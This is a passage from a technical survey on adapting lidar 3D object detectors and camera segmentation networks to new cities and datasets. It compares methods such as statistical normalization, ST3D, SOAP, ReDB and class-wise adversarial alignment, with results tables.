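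These results all concern cars. Average pedestrian height varies little across the five datasets, from 1.75 to 1.84 m, so resizing should help less. Pedestrian detection can still transfer less well than car detection. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) tested four detectors, trained on data from car-mounted lidar, on a lidar mounted on a bicycle. Each scored at least 27 points lower on its worst class of vulnerable road user than on vehicles. From the low sensor position, poles and plants looked more like standing people, which resizing would not fix.

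### Changing the anchor size at test time

Many detectors start from preset boxes, called anchors, and predict how to move and reshape each one to fit an object. Developers normally set the anchor close to the average object size in the training data. Eskandar and colleagues tested nine detectors and found that none scored above 22 for cars when trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI. They then changed the anchors of the seven anchor-based detectors without retraining them. The table shows three of these detectors' 3D AP for cars before and after the change.

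| Detector | Waymo to KITTI | nuScenes to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 16.4 → 66.8 | 5.0 → 41.6 | 18.7 → 21.3 |
| PointPillars | 10.5 → 65.1 | 0.04 → 0.01 | 21.0 → 23.8 |
| PV-RCNN | 9.7 → 40.9 | 14.8 → 26.7 | 20.1 → 22.3 |

The large gains on KITTI support the view that the networks still detect cars there but predict boxes of the wrong size. Changing an anchor is more flexible than adding the mean size difference to every box, because the search can find the size that works best.

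The search also used labels from the target city. Eskandar and colleagues changed one anchor dimension at a time and kept the value with the highest AP on the target validation set, so the scores are optimistic. They present the anchor change as evidence about the detectors, not as a method for places without labels. The best anchor was always smaller than the training anchor, even when the target cars were larger, so the adjustment must compensate for something besides average size.

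Removing anchor boxes doesn't solve the problem. CenterPoint, which doesn't use them, scored 13.9 when trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, below SECOND's 16.4. Random object scaling, which resizes source cars by varying amounts during training, raised SECOND's KITTI score to 41.9 without target data. However, SECOND's score fell from 57.4 to 49.0 on Waymo and from 18.7 to 14.1 on nuScenes. Several self-training methods apply such scaling before they generate pseudo-labels.

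### Later replications and a challenge

*Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) cites the 2020 finding as a reason to take size into account when processing trucks and pedestrians. In *CornerPoint3D* (2025), Zhang, Guan and colleagues repeated statistical normalization on SECOND and CenterPoint, two detectors that are widely used but several years old.

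| Transfer | SECOND | SECOND, normalized | CenterPoint | CenterPoint, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | 9.3 | 55.5 | 13.1 | 56.7 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 11.8 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 18.1 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 16.1 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 18.0 |

The large gain from Waymo to KITTI and the failure to improve much on nuScenes both hold up. The small gains from nuScenes to KITTI are more surprising, because cars in those two datasets differ by about 20% in length and width.

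A better box doesn't necessarily mean a much better estimate of where a collision could happen. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen*, argue that the sides facing the sensor matter most for avoiding other vehicles. They add up three errors, the distance between the nearest corners of the predicted and true boxes and the distances of the two neighboring predicted corners from the true sides. With $G$ for this sum in meters, the score is

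$$\frac{1}{1+G}$$

At a threshold of 0.7, the three errors can total at most 0.43 m. In the *CornerPoint3D* experiments, SECOND was trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI. Normalization raised its ordinary 3D AP about sixfold, but its AP for the near sides of vehicles rose only from 10.9 to 20.5. Adding a second stage trained to locate those sides raised the near-side AP to 34.2 and the ordinary AP to 64.2.

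Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, found a remedy that uses no information about target sizes. Detectors usually receive each point's absolute coordinates. Malić and colleagues instead divided the scan into small cells and described how the points $p_i$ in each cell spread around their mean $\mu$:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\mu)(p_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

This matrix stays the same when the whole group of points shifts, so it describes local shape, not location. With these features and the points' relative positions, the Voxel R-CNN detector's score for cars rose from 19.3 to 78.8 when it was trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, averaged over the three difficulty levels. Relative positions alone raised the score to 74.6, so most of the gain came from removing absolute coordinates.

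This suggests that developers may not need vehicle-size statistics from the new location to correct the wrong box sizes that account for much of the accuracy lost between Waymo and KITTI. A detector that receives only local shape may estimate size more from the visible points and less from the average in its training data. AP can't confirm this because it doesn't separate size errors from position errors.

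Absolute coordinates can also differ between datasets for reasons unrelated to the cities. Datasets use different reference points for height, such as the road or the sensor's mounting point, and researchers usually shift the data to match. When Malić and colleagues skipped this step between nuScenes and KITTI, the ordinary detector's score fell from 28.8 to 20.8 for cars and from 18.7 to 7.7 for pedestrians. The version with local features was nearly unaffected.

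From Waymo to nuScenes, the local features raised the score for cars only from 19.1 to 20.1. In nuScenes, 94% of the occupied cells contain only one or two points, too few to describe a shape. But a different lidar doesn't always cause such a large loss. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* combined several sensor layouts in one dataset with a single labeling format and found a comparatively narrow gap between layouts.

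## Self-training of lidar detectors on unlabeled data from a new place

Statistical normalization adapts a detector to the size of local cars, but it requires their average dimensions and doesn't address other differences between the two places. Self-training needs only unlabeled lidar scans from the target city. The detector's own predictions on those scans serve as labels:

1. Train a detector on labeled scans from the source city.
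2. Run it on unlabeled scans from the target city.
3. Keep the boxes that pass a test of reliability, such as a minimum confidence score. These are the pseudo-labels.
4. Retrain the detector on the target scans, treating the pseudo-labels as if people had drawn them.
5. Return to step 2 with the retrained detector, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the pseudo-labels stop changing.

Retraining can improve a detector because random errors partly cancel. If some boxes are too far left and others too far right, the detector learns something close to the average position.

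Errors in the same direction do not cancel out when a detector retrains on its own pseudo-labels. Suppose cars in the target city are 4.0 m long, and a detector from a city with longer cars predicts lengths between 4.4 and 4.8 m, with an average of 4.6 m. After retraining, the predictions might fall between 4.5 and 4.7 m, which is more consistent but still 0.6 m too long on average. Later rounds won't correct this, because every label the detector trains on is too long.

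Missed cars can make the detector worse. Suppose the confident boxes cover 40 of 100 distant cars. Retraining then treats the lidar points on the other 60 as background. This teaches the detector that small, sparse clusters of points are usually not cars, so it might find only 30 in the next round.

### ST3D

*ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) addresses the size error before self-training begins. It trains the source detector with random object scaling, so that the detector relies less on one typical car size. The table shows SECOND's 3D AP for cars when trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI.

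| Method | 3D AP | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 27.5 | 0% |
| Self-training without object scaling | 34.8 | 16% |
| Object scaling without self-training | 54.7 | 59% |
| Both (ST3D) | 61.8 | 75% |
| Statistical normalization, then self-training | 73.4 | 100% |
| In-city reference | 73.5 | |

Object scaling alone, which uses no data from the target city, provides 27.2 points of ST3D's 34.4-point gain on KITTI. Most of the gain therefore comes from domain generalization, and self-training adds the remaining 7.2 points.

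The rest of ST3D aims to keep bad pseudo-labels out of the loop. A detector's usual confidence score measures how certain the class is, which is a poor guide to how well the box fits. Yang and colleagues added an output $u$ that predicts the box's IoU with the true box. If the actual IoU is $\hat u$, the training loss is

$$-\hat u \log u - (1-\hat u)\log(1-u)$$

which is smallest when $u$ equals $\hat u$. Boxes with a predicted IoU of at least 0.6 become pseudo-labels, and those below 0.25 count as background. Training ignores the regions in between, so an uncertain object counts as neither a car nor background.

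Predictions also fluctuate between rounds, so ST3D stores the pseudo-labels for each scan and merges them with the new ones. When a new box matches a stored box, ST3D keeps the one with the higher predicted IoU rather than averaging them, which could produce a nonsensical box if their headings differ. If no new box matches a stored one, ST3D keeps the stored box after the first miss, treats it as an ignored region after two misses in a row and removes it after three.

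Most of the remaining pseudo-labels are easy cases, because they come from confident predictions. ST3D therefore makes the training examples gradually harder by randomly rotating and resizing objects and whole scenes, widening the range of these changes by 20% at each stage. Using strong changes from the start gave slightly worse results than using moderate ones throughout.

Yang and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on a detector that had already undergone statistical normalization.

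| Step added | 3D AP on KITTI | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical normalization only | 59.2 | |
| Basic self-training | 65.9 | 6.7 |
| Ignoring uncertain boxes | 67.4 | 1.5 |
| Predicted IoU as the confidence score | 70.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory of pseudo-labels | 72.5 | 1.9 |
| Gradually harder examples | 73.4 | 0.9 |

The basic loop accounts for almost half of the 14.2-point gain. It may add less when the starting detector still gets sizes wrong, since even the complete loop gained only 7.3 points without size correction.

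ST3D helped much less on some other pairs of datasets. The next table shows the share of the 3D AP gap that it closed with each of two detectors.

| Transfer | SECOND | PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | 75% | 71% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 60% | 74% |
| Waymo to Lyft | 34% | 15% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 17% | 9% |

On nuScenes, SECOND's score rose only from 17.2 to 20.2, compared with 34.9 for the in-city reference. Object scaling, like statistical normalization, helps little for this pair of datasets, where sparse lidar data is a bigger problem than car size. Yang and colleagues conclude that point density matters more in the target data than in the source data.

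### Better labels from recorded drives

The detector in a moving car can use only past and present scans, but software that labels a recording afterwards can also use later ones. *Exploiting Playbacks in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Object Detection* (You, Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) uses these later scans to label distant cars that the detector missed. The paper suggests that a car could replay its drives and retrain its detector while parked overnight.

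Their method first links confident detections of the same car into a track, assuming roughly constant speed and heading. A second pass backwards in time smooths the track. The three most confident detections set the car's size for the whole track. The method then fills gaps and extends the track at both ends. For example, if an oncoming car is first detected 40 m away and the distance is shrinking by 15 m each second, it was about 70 m away two seconds earlier. The detector searches a small area around that position and accepts a box that would normally be too uncertain. The extension stops after three frames in a row without a match.

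The next table shows the 3D AP of PointRCNN, trained on Argoverse and tested on KITTI, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Distance | Unadapted | Ordinary self-training | With playbacks | In-city reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 88.8 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| 30–50 m | 65.2 | 68.5 | 72.4 | 79.9 |
| 50–80 m | 13.9 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 36.3 |

Beyond 50 m, playbacks raise the share of the performance gap closed from 38% to 52%. Most of the gain over ordinary self-training comes from correcting box sizes along each track and extending the tracks. Filling gaps in the middle of tracks adds no measurable improvement. The boxes for distant cars remain imprecise. At a threshold of 0.7, the adapted detector scores 3.4 beyond 50 m, compared with 9.8 for the local detector.

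You et al. also trained a detector on KITTI's city and campus scenes and adapted it to residential streets and other roads, with the same lidar throughout. For cars beyond 50 m, at a threshold of 0.5, ordinary self-training raised the score from 30.9 to 31.2, while playbacks raised it to 35.3. Extra labels for distant cars might also have helped on the original roads, so this gain doesn't necessarily come from adapting to a new place.

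*SOAP* (Huang, Abdelzad and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, which works for parked cars. It combines all the scans from a 20-second recording into one point cloud, using the recording car's known position to align them. A parked car that had a few points in each scan then has a dense outline seen from several sides, while moving cars become smeared streaks. Combining the scans also removes the lidar's scan lines, which makes data from different lidars more alike.

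Huang and colleagues train a separate detector on combined source scans to find objects that stayed still. Some cars are parked for most of a recording and then drive off, so a simple speed limit would reject objects with a clear outline. Instead, each box $b_i$ of an object receives a score based on its overlap with the object's other boxes:

$$\text{score}(b_i) = \sum_j \frac{C(b_j)}{\sum_k C(b_k)}\,\text{IoU}(b_i,b_j)$$

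where $C(b_j)$ is the number of lidar points in box $b_j$. If 90% of a car's points come from the time it was parked and the rest from somewhere else, its score at the parking spot is 0.9. This is enough to count as stationary, since the cut-offs are 0.7 for nuScenes and 0.85 for Waymo. In the target data, the method keeps only boxes that recur at the same spot across several frames. It then adds an ordinary detector's boxes to cover moving cars.

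Better pseudo-labels made a large difference in transfer between nuScenes and Waymo. A CenterPoint detector trained on nuScenes scored 23.5 on Waymo, compared with 77.2 for the in-city reference. ST3D raised the score to 28.6 with its usual pseudo-labels, closing 10% of the gap, and to 46.4 with SOAP's, closing 43%. From Waymo to nuScenes, SOAP raised the share of the gap closed from 24% to 31%, on a score that ignores box size.

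SOAP's benefit depends on how many objects stand still. Huang and colleagues found that between 67% and 79% of vehicles in four large datasets were stationary at some point. The share of pedestrians who were stationary is much smaller, so the method should improve pedestrian detection less. On Waymo, SOAP's labels raised ST3D's score for stationary cars from 27.1 to 48.6 and its score for cars moving at 3 to 10 m/s from 28.8 to 34.4.

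Repeated drives along one road can provide another check on pseudo-labels. Software can align scans from several days and find which points recur. A wall returns points on every drive, but the space where a car passed on Monday is usually empty on Tuesday. A confident box around a hedge covers points that hardly change, so the loop can discard it. A cluster that appears on only one drive may be a car that the detector missed. This evidence doesn't depend on the detector, so it could keep missed cars from being treated as background in the next round. The check would fail for a car that stays parked for weeks, and the alignment requires precise positions. Many owners drive the same routes regularly, as You et al. point out, so their cars could collect suitable recordings without special trips.

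### Rare classes and unreliable boxes

Most early studies adapted detectors for one class at a time, usually cars, but a self-driving car needs a detector for all classes. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Domain-Adaptive 3D Object Detection by Reliable, Diverse and Class-balanced Pseudo-Labeling*, found that earlier methods did considerably worse when one detector learned all classes together. The Waymo dataset has 91 times as many cars as bicycles. A detector trained on so few bicycles produces few good pseudo-labels for them, which makes the shortage worse in the next round of self-training.

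ReDB pastes equal numbers of objects from each class into the target scans. At first most of these are labeled source objects, and pseudo-labeled target objects gradually replace them. ReDB also tests each pseudo-label by copying the object's points into a source scan and running the detector again. If the new box overlaps the old one with an IoU below 0.6, ReDB discards the label, since the detection probably depended on the surroundings. Finally, it keeps fewer objects with the most common shapes so that small, nearby cars don't dominate the training.

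Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo Label Refinery for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Cross-dataset 3D Object Detection*, focus on boxes with predicted IoUs between 0.25 and 0.6. Training on such boxes adds false objects, but deleting them and their points deprives the detector of hard examples. Their method, PERE, replaces some of these boxes with a copy of a confidently detected object of the same class, scaled to fit, and deletes the points in the others. For a predicted IoU of $u$, the probability of replacement is

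$$P = \frac{u - 0.25}{0.6 - 0.25}$$

so a box with a predicted IoU of 0.5 has a 71% chance of receiving a copied object. In tests from nuScenes to KITTI with PV-RCNN, this step raised the score for cars from 62.9 to 68.3, the largest gain of any part. PERE also tries to stop the detector from confusing classes that have similar numbers of points. An average pedestrian in Waymo has more lidar points than an average car in nuScenes.

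The table shows each method's 3D AP with SECOND trained on all three classes together. The IoU threshold is 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for the other classes.

| Transfer | Class | ReDB: unadapted → adapted | ReDB: in-city reference | PERE: unadapted → adapted | PERE: in-city reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | Cars | 19.8 → 54.1 | 73.5 | 19.1 → 49.5 | 75.9 |
| | Pedestrians | 31.3 → 48.2 | 41.3 | 34.9 → 36.7 | 39.9 |
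| | Cyclists | 35.5 → 48.0 | 60.3 | 41.1 → 43.7 | 52.9 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Cars | 7.7 → 51.3 | 73.5 | 25.1 → 66.8 | 75.9 |
| | Pedestrians | 16.9 → 18.4 | 41.3 | 21.7 → 35.5 | 39.9 |
| | Cyclists | 2.4 → 8.6 | 60.3 | 6.7 → 19.4 | 52.9 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | Cars | 17.2 → 18.6 | 34.9 | 16.3 → 23.8 | 35.6 |
| | Pedestrians | 0.6 → 2.1 | 18.9 | 5.3 → 11.5 | 19.9 |
| | Cyclists | 0.9 → 5.2 | 11.7 | 2.6 → 5.8 | 12.1 |

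Cyclists remain a serious weakness when the source is nuScenes. Both methods at least double the unadapted score on KITTI, but the adapted detectors still miss or misplace most cyclists that a local detector would find. On pedestrians, ReDB adapted from Waymo to KITTI beats the in-city reference by 7 points, mostly because the reference has little KITTI data to train on, while Waymo has millions of pedestrian labels.

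The ReDB and PERE results differ enough that the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable. For pedestrian detection transferred from Waymo to KITTI, ReDB gains 16.9 points and PERE only 1.8. Both studies also reran ST3D with SECOND on that transfer, and it scored 49.2 for cars in ReDB's tests and 42.7 in PERE's, compared with 61.8 in the original single-class experiment. Rankings of methods are more trustworthy within one study than across several, although even within one study the researchers have usually adapted and rerun their competitors' code.

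Another source of noise is a mismatch between a pseudo-label and the points inside it. *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhao, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes how DALI (Lu and Radha, 2024) addresses this. DALI rescales the coordinates of target scans before the source detector labels them, and it uses synthetic points that fit the boxes better. For example, enlarging a KITTI scan by 23% would make its average car as long as the average Waymo car, and shrinking the predicted boxes by the same factor would return them to the original scale.

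### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Zhao and colleagues' method, MMAssist, uses camera images during training, but the trained detector needs only lidar. A general-purpose image detector finds cars more than 30 m away, where the lidar detector often misses them, and MMAssist converts these detections into extra 3D pseudo-labels. It also trains the lidar detector's features to agree with image features and written descriptions of the same object, since these should differ less between datasets than lidar points do.

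The next table compares PV-RCNN's 3D AP for cars under several methods. DTS varies the number of lidar beams during training, and CMT trains on a mixture of source and target data.

| Method | Waymo to KITTI | nuScenes to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 22.0 | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| ST3D (2021) | 64.8 | 70.9 | 23.0 |
| DTS (2023) | 68.1 | 71.8 | 26.2 |
| CMT (2024) | 74.5 | 75.5 | 26.4 |
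| MMAssist (2025) | 72.7 | 78.1 | 27.0 |
| In-city reference | 82.5 | 82.5 | 38.6 |

On KITTI, the best methods now close about 87% to 90% of the gap for cars. On nuScenes, MMAssist closes only 32%, though it closes 42% with SECOND and 49% with PointPillars. Four years of work have therefore nearly solved the transfers where car size was the main problem, but have made much less progress where the target lidar is sparse.

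ST3D remains in use. *Towards Cross-Platform Generalization* (2026) uses it to adapt detectors moved between platforms, with a separate confidence threshold for each class. *MUSDA* (2026) shows how much preparing the data can matter, even when the preparation has nothing to do with a change of city. For a detector that uses lidar and cameras, shifting the coordinates to match between nuScenes and Waymo raised the score for cars from 25.8 to 34.2 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Removing the lidar's intensity readings then raised it to 44.0. Over the same two steps, the score for pedestrians fell from 17.3 to 12.2.

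### Settings tuned on target labels

Self-training doesn't use target labels for training, but researchers often have them for testing and may use them to choose settings. ST3D's threshold for accepting a pseudo-label shows how much this can help. With statistical normalization, the default threshold of 0.6 gives a score of 73.4 on KITTI, the highest for any threshold Yang and colleagues tested. A threshold of 0.5 gives 70.2, and 0.7 gives 66.2. A developer who chose 0.7 would get only half the gain from self-training and would have no labels with which to detect the mistake.

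The best threshold may also vary between transfers. When Huang and colleagues ran ST3D in both directions between nuScenes and Waymo, they used acceptance thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, depending on the direction and the source of the pseudo-labels.

A fairer procedure is to tune on one transfer and keep the settings fixed for the rest. Yurong You and colleagues tuned their playback method on the transfer from Argoverse to KITTI. With the same settings, it beat ordinary self-training for cars beyond 50 m on all 15 other transfers to KITTI, Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo, measured in bird's-eye view at an IoU of 0.5. Results on the four transfers to nuScenes were erratic, but even the detector trained on nuScenes itself scored only 3.5 at that distance.

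### A new area within Waymo's data

Nearly all of these tests change the lidar along with the place. The test that comes closest to changing only the place is in *Pseudo-labeling for Scalable 3D Object Detection*. Caine, Roelofs and colleagues at Google and Waymo (2021) trained on labels from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, and treated Waymo's recordings from Kirkland, Washington, as unlabeled. Vehicles in Kirkland are almost the same average size as in the training cities, so size correction could explain little of any improvement. But Kirkland is rainier, and rain adds noise to the lidar data, so the test still doesn't isolate the effect of the streets.

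Caine and colleagues use two detectors. The large teacher combines four successive scans and is too slow to run in a car. It trains on the human labels and then produces pseudo-labels for the other recordings. The small student takes one scan at a time and trains on both sets of labels. They usually run this process once, because further rounds brought only a small gain. Ignoring boxes with medium confidence helped ST3D but did not improve their results.

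The first experiment used only 10% of the labeled recordings from the source cities. The table compares the AP of a student with that of the same small detector trained only on the human labels.

| Class | Area | Human labels only | With pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Source cities | 49.1 | 58.9 |
| Pedestrians | Source cities | 53.4 | 64.6 |
| Vehicles | Kirkland | 26.1 | 37.2 |
| Pedestrians | Kirkland | 14.5 | 27.1 |

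For vehicles, the student matched or beat a detector trained on five times as many human labels. For pedestrians in Kirkland, it beat one trained on ten times as many. The reduced need for labels comes partly from using a larger teacher, since a small detector can learn from a larger one's predictions even when the location doesn't change.

The second experiment used all roughly 800 labeled recordings from the source cities and varied what else the student received. The next table shows AP on Kirkland's validation set.

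| Added training data | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 24.8 |
| 80 labeled Kirkland recordings | 45.0 | 30.3 |
| 560 unlabeled Kirkland recordings | 44.5 | 28.4 |
| About 8,000 unlabeled Kirkland recordings | 48.0 | 29.3 |
| The same, plus about 67,000 from San Francisco | 49.7 | 27.3 |

For vehicles, 560 unlabeled recordings improved detection almost as much as 80 labeled ones, and 8,000 improved it more. Adding the 8,000 Kirkland recordings raised the vehicle score by 6.2 points in Kirkland but only 2.1 in the source cities, so much of the gain was specific to the new area. It is unknown how much of the transfer gap this closes, because 80 labeled recordings are too few to give a strong in-city reference.

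Self-training helped pedestrian detection less than vehicle detection. None of the unlabeled sets matched the 80 labeled recordings, and adding San Francisco data lowered the score. On the separate Kirkland test set, training with all 75,000 unlabeled recordings raised the vehicle score from 49.3 to 56.2 but lowered the pedestrian score from 37.5 to 36.1. Only 22% of the labeled validation scenes in Kirkland contain a pedestrian, compared with 70% in the source cities. Caine and colleagues suspect that training on so many scenes without pedestrians biases the student, and they suggest choosing which pseudo-labeled scenes to use.

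## Camera segmentation of road scenes in other cities

A camera image records colors, materials and lettering that a lidar scan mostly misses, so differences in how streets look affect camera models more directly. *No More Discrimination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect on semantic segmentation by running a network trained on Cityscapes, whose images come mostly from Germany, without adaptation on photographs from four distant cities. The distances in the table are approximate.

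| City | mIoU | Distance from Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt (Cityscapes) | 64.6 | |
| Rome | 38.2 | 1,000 km |
| Tokyo | 39.2 | 9,300 km |
| Taipei | 35.1 | 9,400 km |
| Rio de Janeiro | 38.5 | 9,600 km |

The photographs came from Google Street View. In each city, Chen and colleagues chose 1,600 random places and downloaded two images of each, taken on different dates. Image-processing experts then labeled 100 images per city with 13 of the Cityscapes classes, for testing only.

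Chen and colleagues' scores don't support the trend they saw, in which accuracy fell more in cities farther from Frankfurt. Tokyo is about nine times as far from Frankfurt as Rome is but scored one point higher, and Taipei scored four points below Tokyo at almost the same distance. They also attributed Taipei's drop in accuracy to the shop signs that cover many buildings and the scooters that fill the roads, both of which are uncommon in Frankfurt.

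Differences other than the city could also have contributed to the drop of 25 to 30 points. The new images came from Google's camera instead of the one on the Cityscapes car, and different people drew the labels. These changes were the same for all four cities, which may be why scores were no higher in Rome than in Tokyo or Rio.

### Adversarial alignment

To adapt the network, Chen and colleagues used the unlabeled Street View images to align its features between the two places. They took the basic method from *FCNs in the Wild* (2016). A feature extractor turns each image into a coarse grid of cells, and a label predictor turns the cells' features into classes. A third network, the discriminator, receives the features of one cell $n$ and estimates the probability $p_n$ that it comes from the source city. Training then works as follows:

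1. Train the discriminator to give high probabilities to source cells and low ones to target cells.
2. Train the feature extractor with these two answers swapped, so that it learns features that fool the discriminator.
3. Alternate between the two steps, while also training the extractor and the label predictor on the labeled source images. Without this, the extractor could win by producing features that contain no information at all.

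The discriminator minimizes the first of these losses and the extractor the second:

$$L_D = -\sum_{\text{source}} \log p_n - \sum_{\text{target}} \log(1-p_n)$$

$$L_F = -\sum_{\text{source}} \log(1-p_n) - \sum_{\text{target}} \log p_n$$

The extractor could instead be trained to maximize $L_D$, but it would learn very slowly whenever the discriminator classifies cells accurately. Suppose the discriminator gives a Taipei cell a probability of only 0.01 of being from Cityscapes. Under $L_D$, the extractor's training signal from this cell is proportional to $p_n$, or 0.01. Under $L_F$, it is proportional to $1-p_n$, or 0.99, which is 99 times as strong.

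In *FCNs in the Wild*, adversarial training between groups of cities within Cityscapes raised mIoU by 3.6 points. The same kind of training added only 2.6 points on average in Chen and colleagues' four cities, although much lower starting scores left more room to improve.

### Aligning each class separately

The discriminator classifies features only as source or target, so adversarial training could succeed even if it matched the features of Taipei's scooters to those of German cars. Chen and colleagues therefore added a separate discriminator for each class, so that buildings are compared with buildings and roads with roads.

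This requires knowing which class each target cell belongs to. The target images have no labels, so the method uses soft pseudo-labels, which are the network's predicted class probabilities averaged over the pixels in a cell. If these averages are 70% building and 30% vegetation, the cell gets a weight of 0.7 for the building discriminator and 0.3 for the vegetation one. The method also rescales the weights so that common classes such as road don't dominate. Soft labels keep some of the network's uncertainty, but they can still be wrong. For example, if the network misclassifies a scooter as a bicycle, the method will mostly align it with German bicycles.

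Comparing the paired photographs corrects some of these mistakes. Software matches pixels between the two images of a place and divides the images into small regions of similar color. A region with more than three matched pixels counts as static, because a moving object would probably have gone by the second date. The method then sets the probability of each movable class in that region to zero and rescales the rest. If the network had predicted 50% bus, 40% building and 10% traffic sign, the corrected label would be 80% building and 20% traffic sign. The comparison can't help distinguish one static class from another, such as a shop sign from a traffic sign.

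The full method, which also includes global alignment, raised the mean score over the four cities from 37.8 to 42.0. Class-wise alignment added 0.9 points on average, and using static objects added another 0.6, though the scores for individual cities imply about 0.7.

Some classes changed far more than this average, and some of these got worse. The table shows IoU before and after adaptation with the full method.

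| Class | Rome | Rio | Tokyo | Taipei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 88.1 → 82.8 | 80.8 → 69.5 | 75.7 → 64.3 | 81.4 → 82.1 |
| Motorcycle | 6.1 → 25.9 | 11.5 → 27.9 | 1.6 → 8.9 | 15.3 → 26.5 |
| Person | 21.6 → 29.5 | 38.2 → 39.3 | 39.3 → 42.7 | 10.9 → 16.8 |
| Traffic sign | 10.7 → 22.2 | 3.7 → 7.5 | 5.6 → 12.7 | 4.3 → 7.6 |
| Traffic light | 0.1 → 0.0 | 4.7 → 2.4 | 8.7 → 12.3 | 5.9 → 13.1 |

Motorcycles account for about a quarter of the gain in mIoU. Sky segmentation got worse in three cities, including an 11.3-point drop in Rio. About half of that drop came with global alignment. One possible reason is the theoretical limit on alignment when class shares differ, since a street lined with tall buildings shows less sky than a wide one. A network fine-tuned on labeled images from Rio scored 85.4 on sky, so the class isn't inherently hard to segment there.

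### Why the upper bound is a weak ceiling

Chen and colleagues call that fine-tuned network the upper bound. They divided each city's 100 labeled images into ten groups, fine-tuned the Cityscapes network on 90 images, tested it on the other ten, and averaged the results over ten rounds. It scored 43.8 in Rome, 49.1 in Rio, 48.3 in Tokyo and 46.4 in Taipei. Measured against these in-city scores, the transfer gap is 6 to 11 points, much smaller than the drop from Frankfurt. Adaptation closes 84% of the gap in Rome and about 40% in the other cities.

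Ninety images are too few to train a strong reference network. Cityscapes has 2,975 training images, and a random sample of 90 may contain hardly any buses. After fine-tuning on Rome's labels, the network's IoU for buses there fell from 30.4 to 10.6, while the adapted network, which had no labels from Rome, scored 37.5. In Rio, the IoU for traffic lights fell from 4.7 to zero. Testing on ten images at a time adds noise, because a single bus can determine a round's score for that class. Adaptation therefore closed a high share of the gap in Rome partly because the reference was poor.

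### Later work on the same four cities

Results from 2021 confirm that this upper bound was low. *Road Scenes Segmentation Across Different Domains by Disentangling Latent Representations* (2021) reports its gains over a newer network trained only on Cityscapes, and the unadapted scores in the next table follow from those gains. Without any data from the four cities, that network beat the upper bound by seven points in Rome and came within half a point of it in the other three.

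| Model | Rome | Rio | Tokyo | Taipei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted, 2017 | 38.2 | 38.5 | 39.2 | 35.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, full method | 42.9 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 39.6 |
| Fine-tuned on 90 local images, 2017 | 43.8 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| Unadapted, 2021 | 51.0 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 46.3 |
| Output-space alignment | 53.8 | 51.6 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Disentangled features, 2021 | 56.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

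The better unadapted network raised the average by almost 11 points, compared with 4.2 for Chen and colleagues' adaptation and 3.6 for the 2021 method. Its scores also fit the distance claim a little better, since Rome now has the highest score. But the other three cities are almost equally far from Frankfurt, and their scores still differ by up to 2.6 points.

Output-space alignment, introduced in *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), gives the discriminator the predicted class maps instead of the internal features. Buildings in Tokyo and Frankfurt may look different, but in both cities the road is usually at the bottom of the image, with buildings at the sides and sky above. The discriminator can therefore detect an implausible layout, such as patches of road in the sky, without comparing the cities' colors and textures.

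*Shallow Features Guide Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation at Class Boundaries* (2021) lists the method's results by class. Sky does not collapse, scoring 87.3 in Rio and 90.9 in Tokyo. The weak classes are small or rare objects, such as traffic lights (9.3 in Rio), buses (4.2 in Tokyo) and riders (12.5 in Taipei). The study's own method, which concentrates on the boundaries between classes, reached an mIoU of 60 in Rome and gained 7.8 points over its unadapted model in Taipei.

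Other researchers used self-training, as with lidar detectors. A single confidence threshold favors the classes the network already recognizes well. It might accept 80% of the road pixels but only 1% of the motorcycle pixels, so motorcycles almost disappear from the next round of training. Class-balanced self-training sets a separate threshold for each class, for example by accepting the most confident 20% of the pixels in every class and increasing that share in later rounds. *Self-training via Metric Learning for Source-Free Domain Adaptation of Semantic Segmentation* (2022) tested self-training on the four cities without using the source images during adaptation. This would suit a developer who has the trained model but not its training data.

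### Foundation models on unseen streets

Since about 2024, most of the progress has come from vision foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge image collections and reused for many tasks. The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a shift from classic methods to these models and a large improvement in scores. Researchers now usually train on Cityscapes and test, without adaptation, on BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas rather than on the four Street View cities. BDD100K contains American driving images, and Mapillary Vistas contains street photographs from six continents. The next table gives some of the mIoU scores collected in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which proposes the SIFR method.

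| Method | Type of network | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBN (2018) | ResNet | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| SAW (2022) | ResNet | 53.0 | 59.8 |
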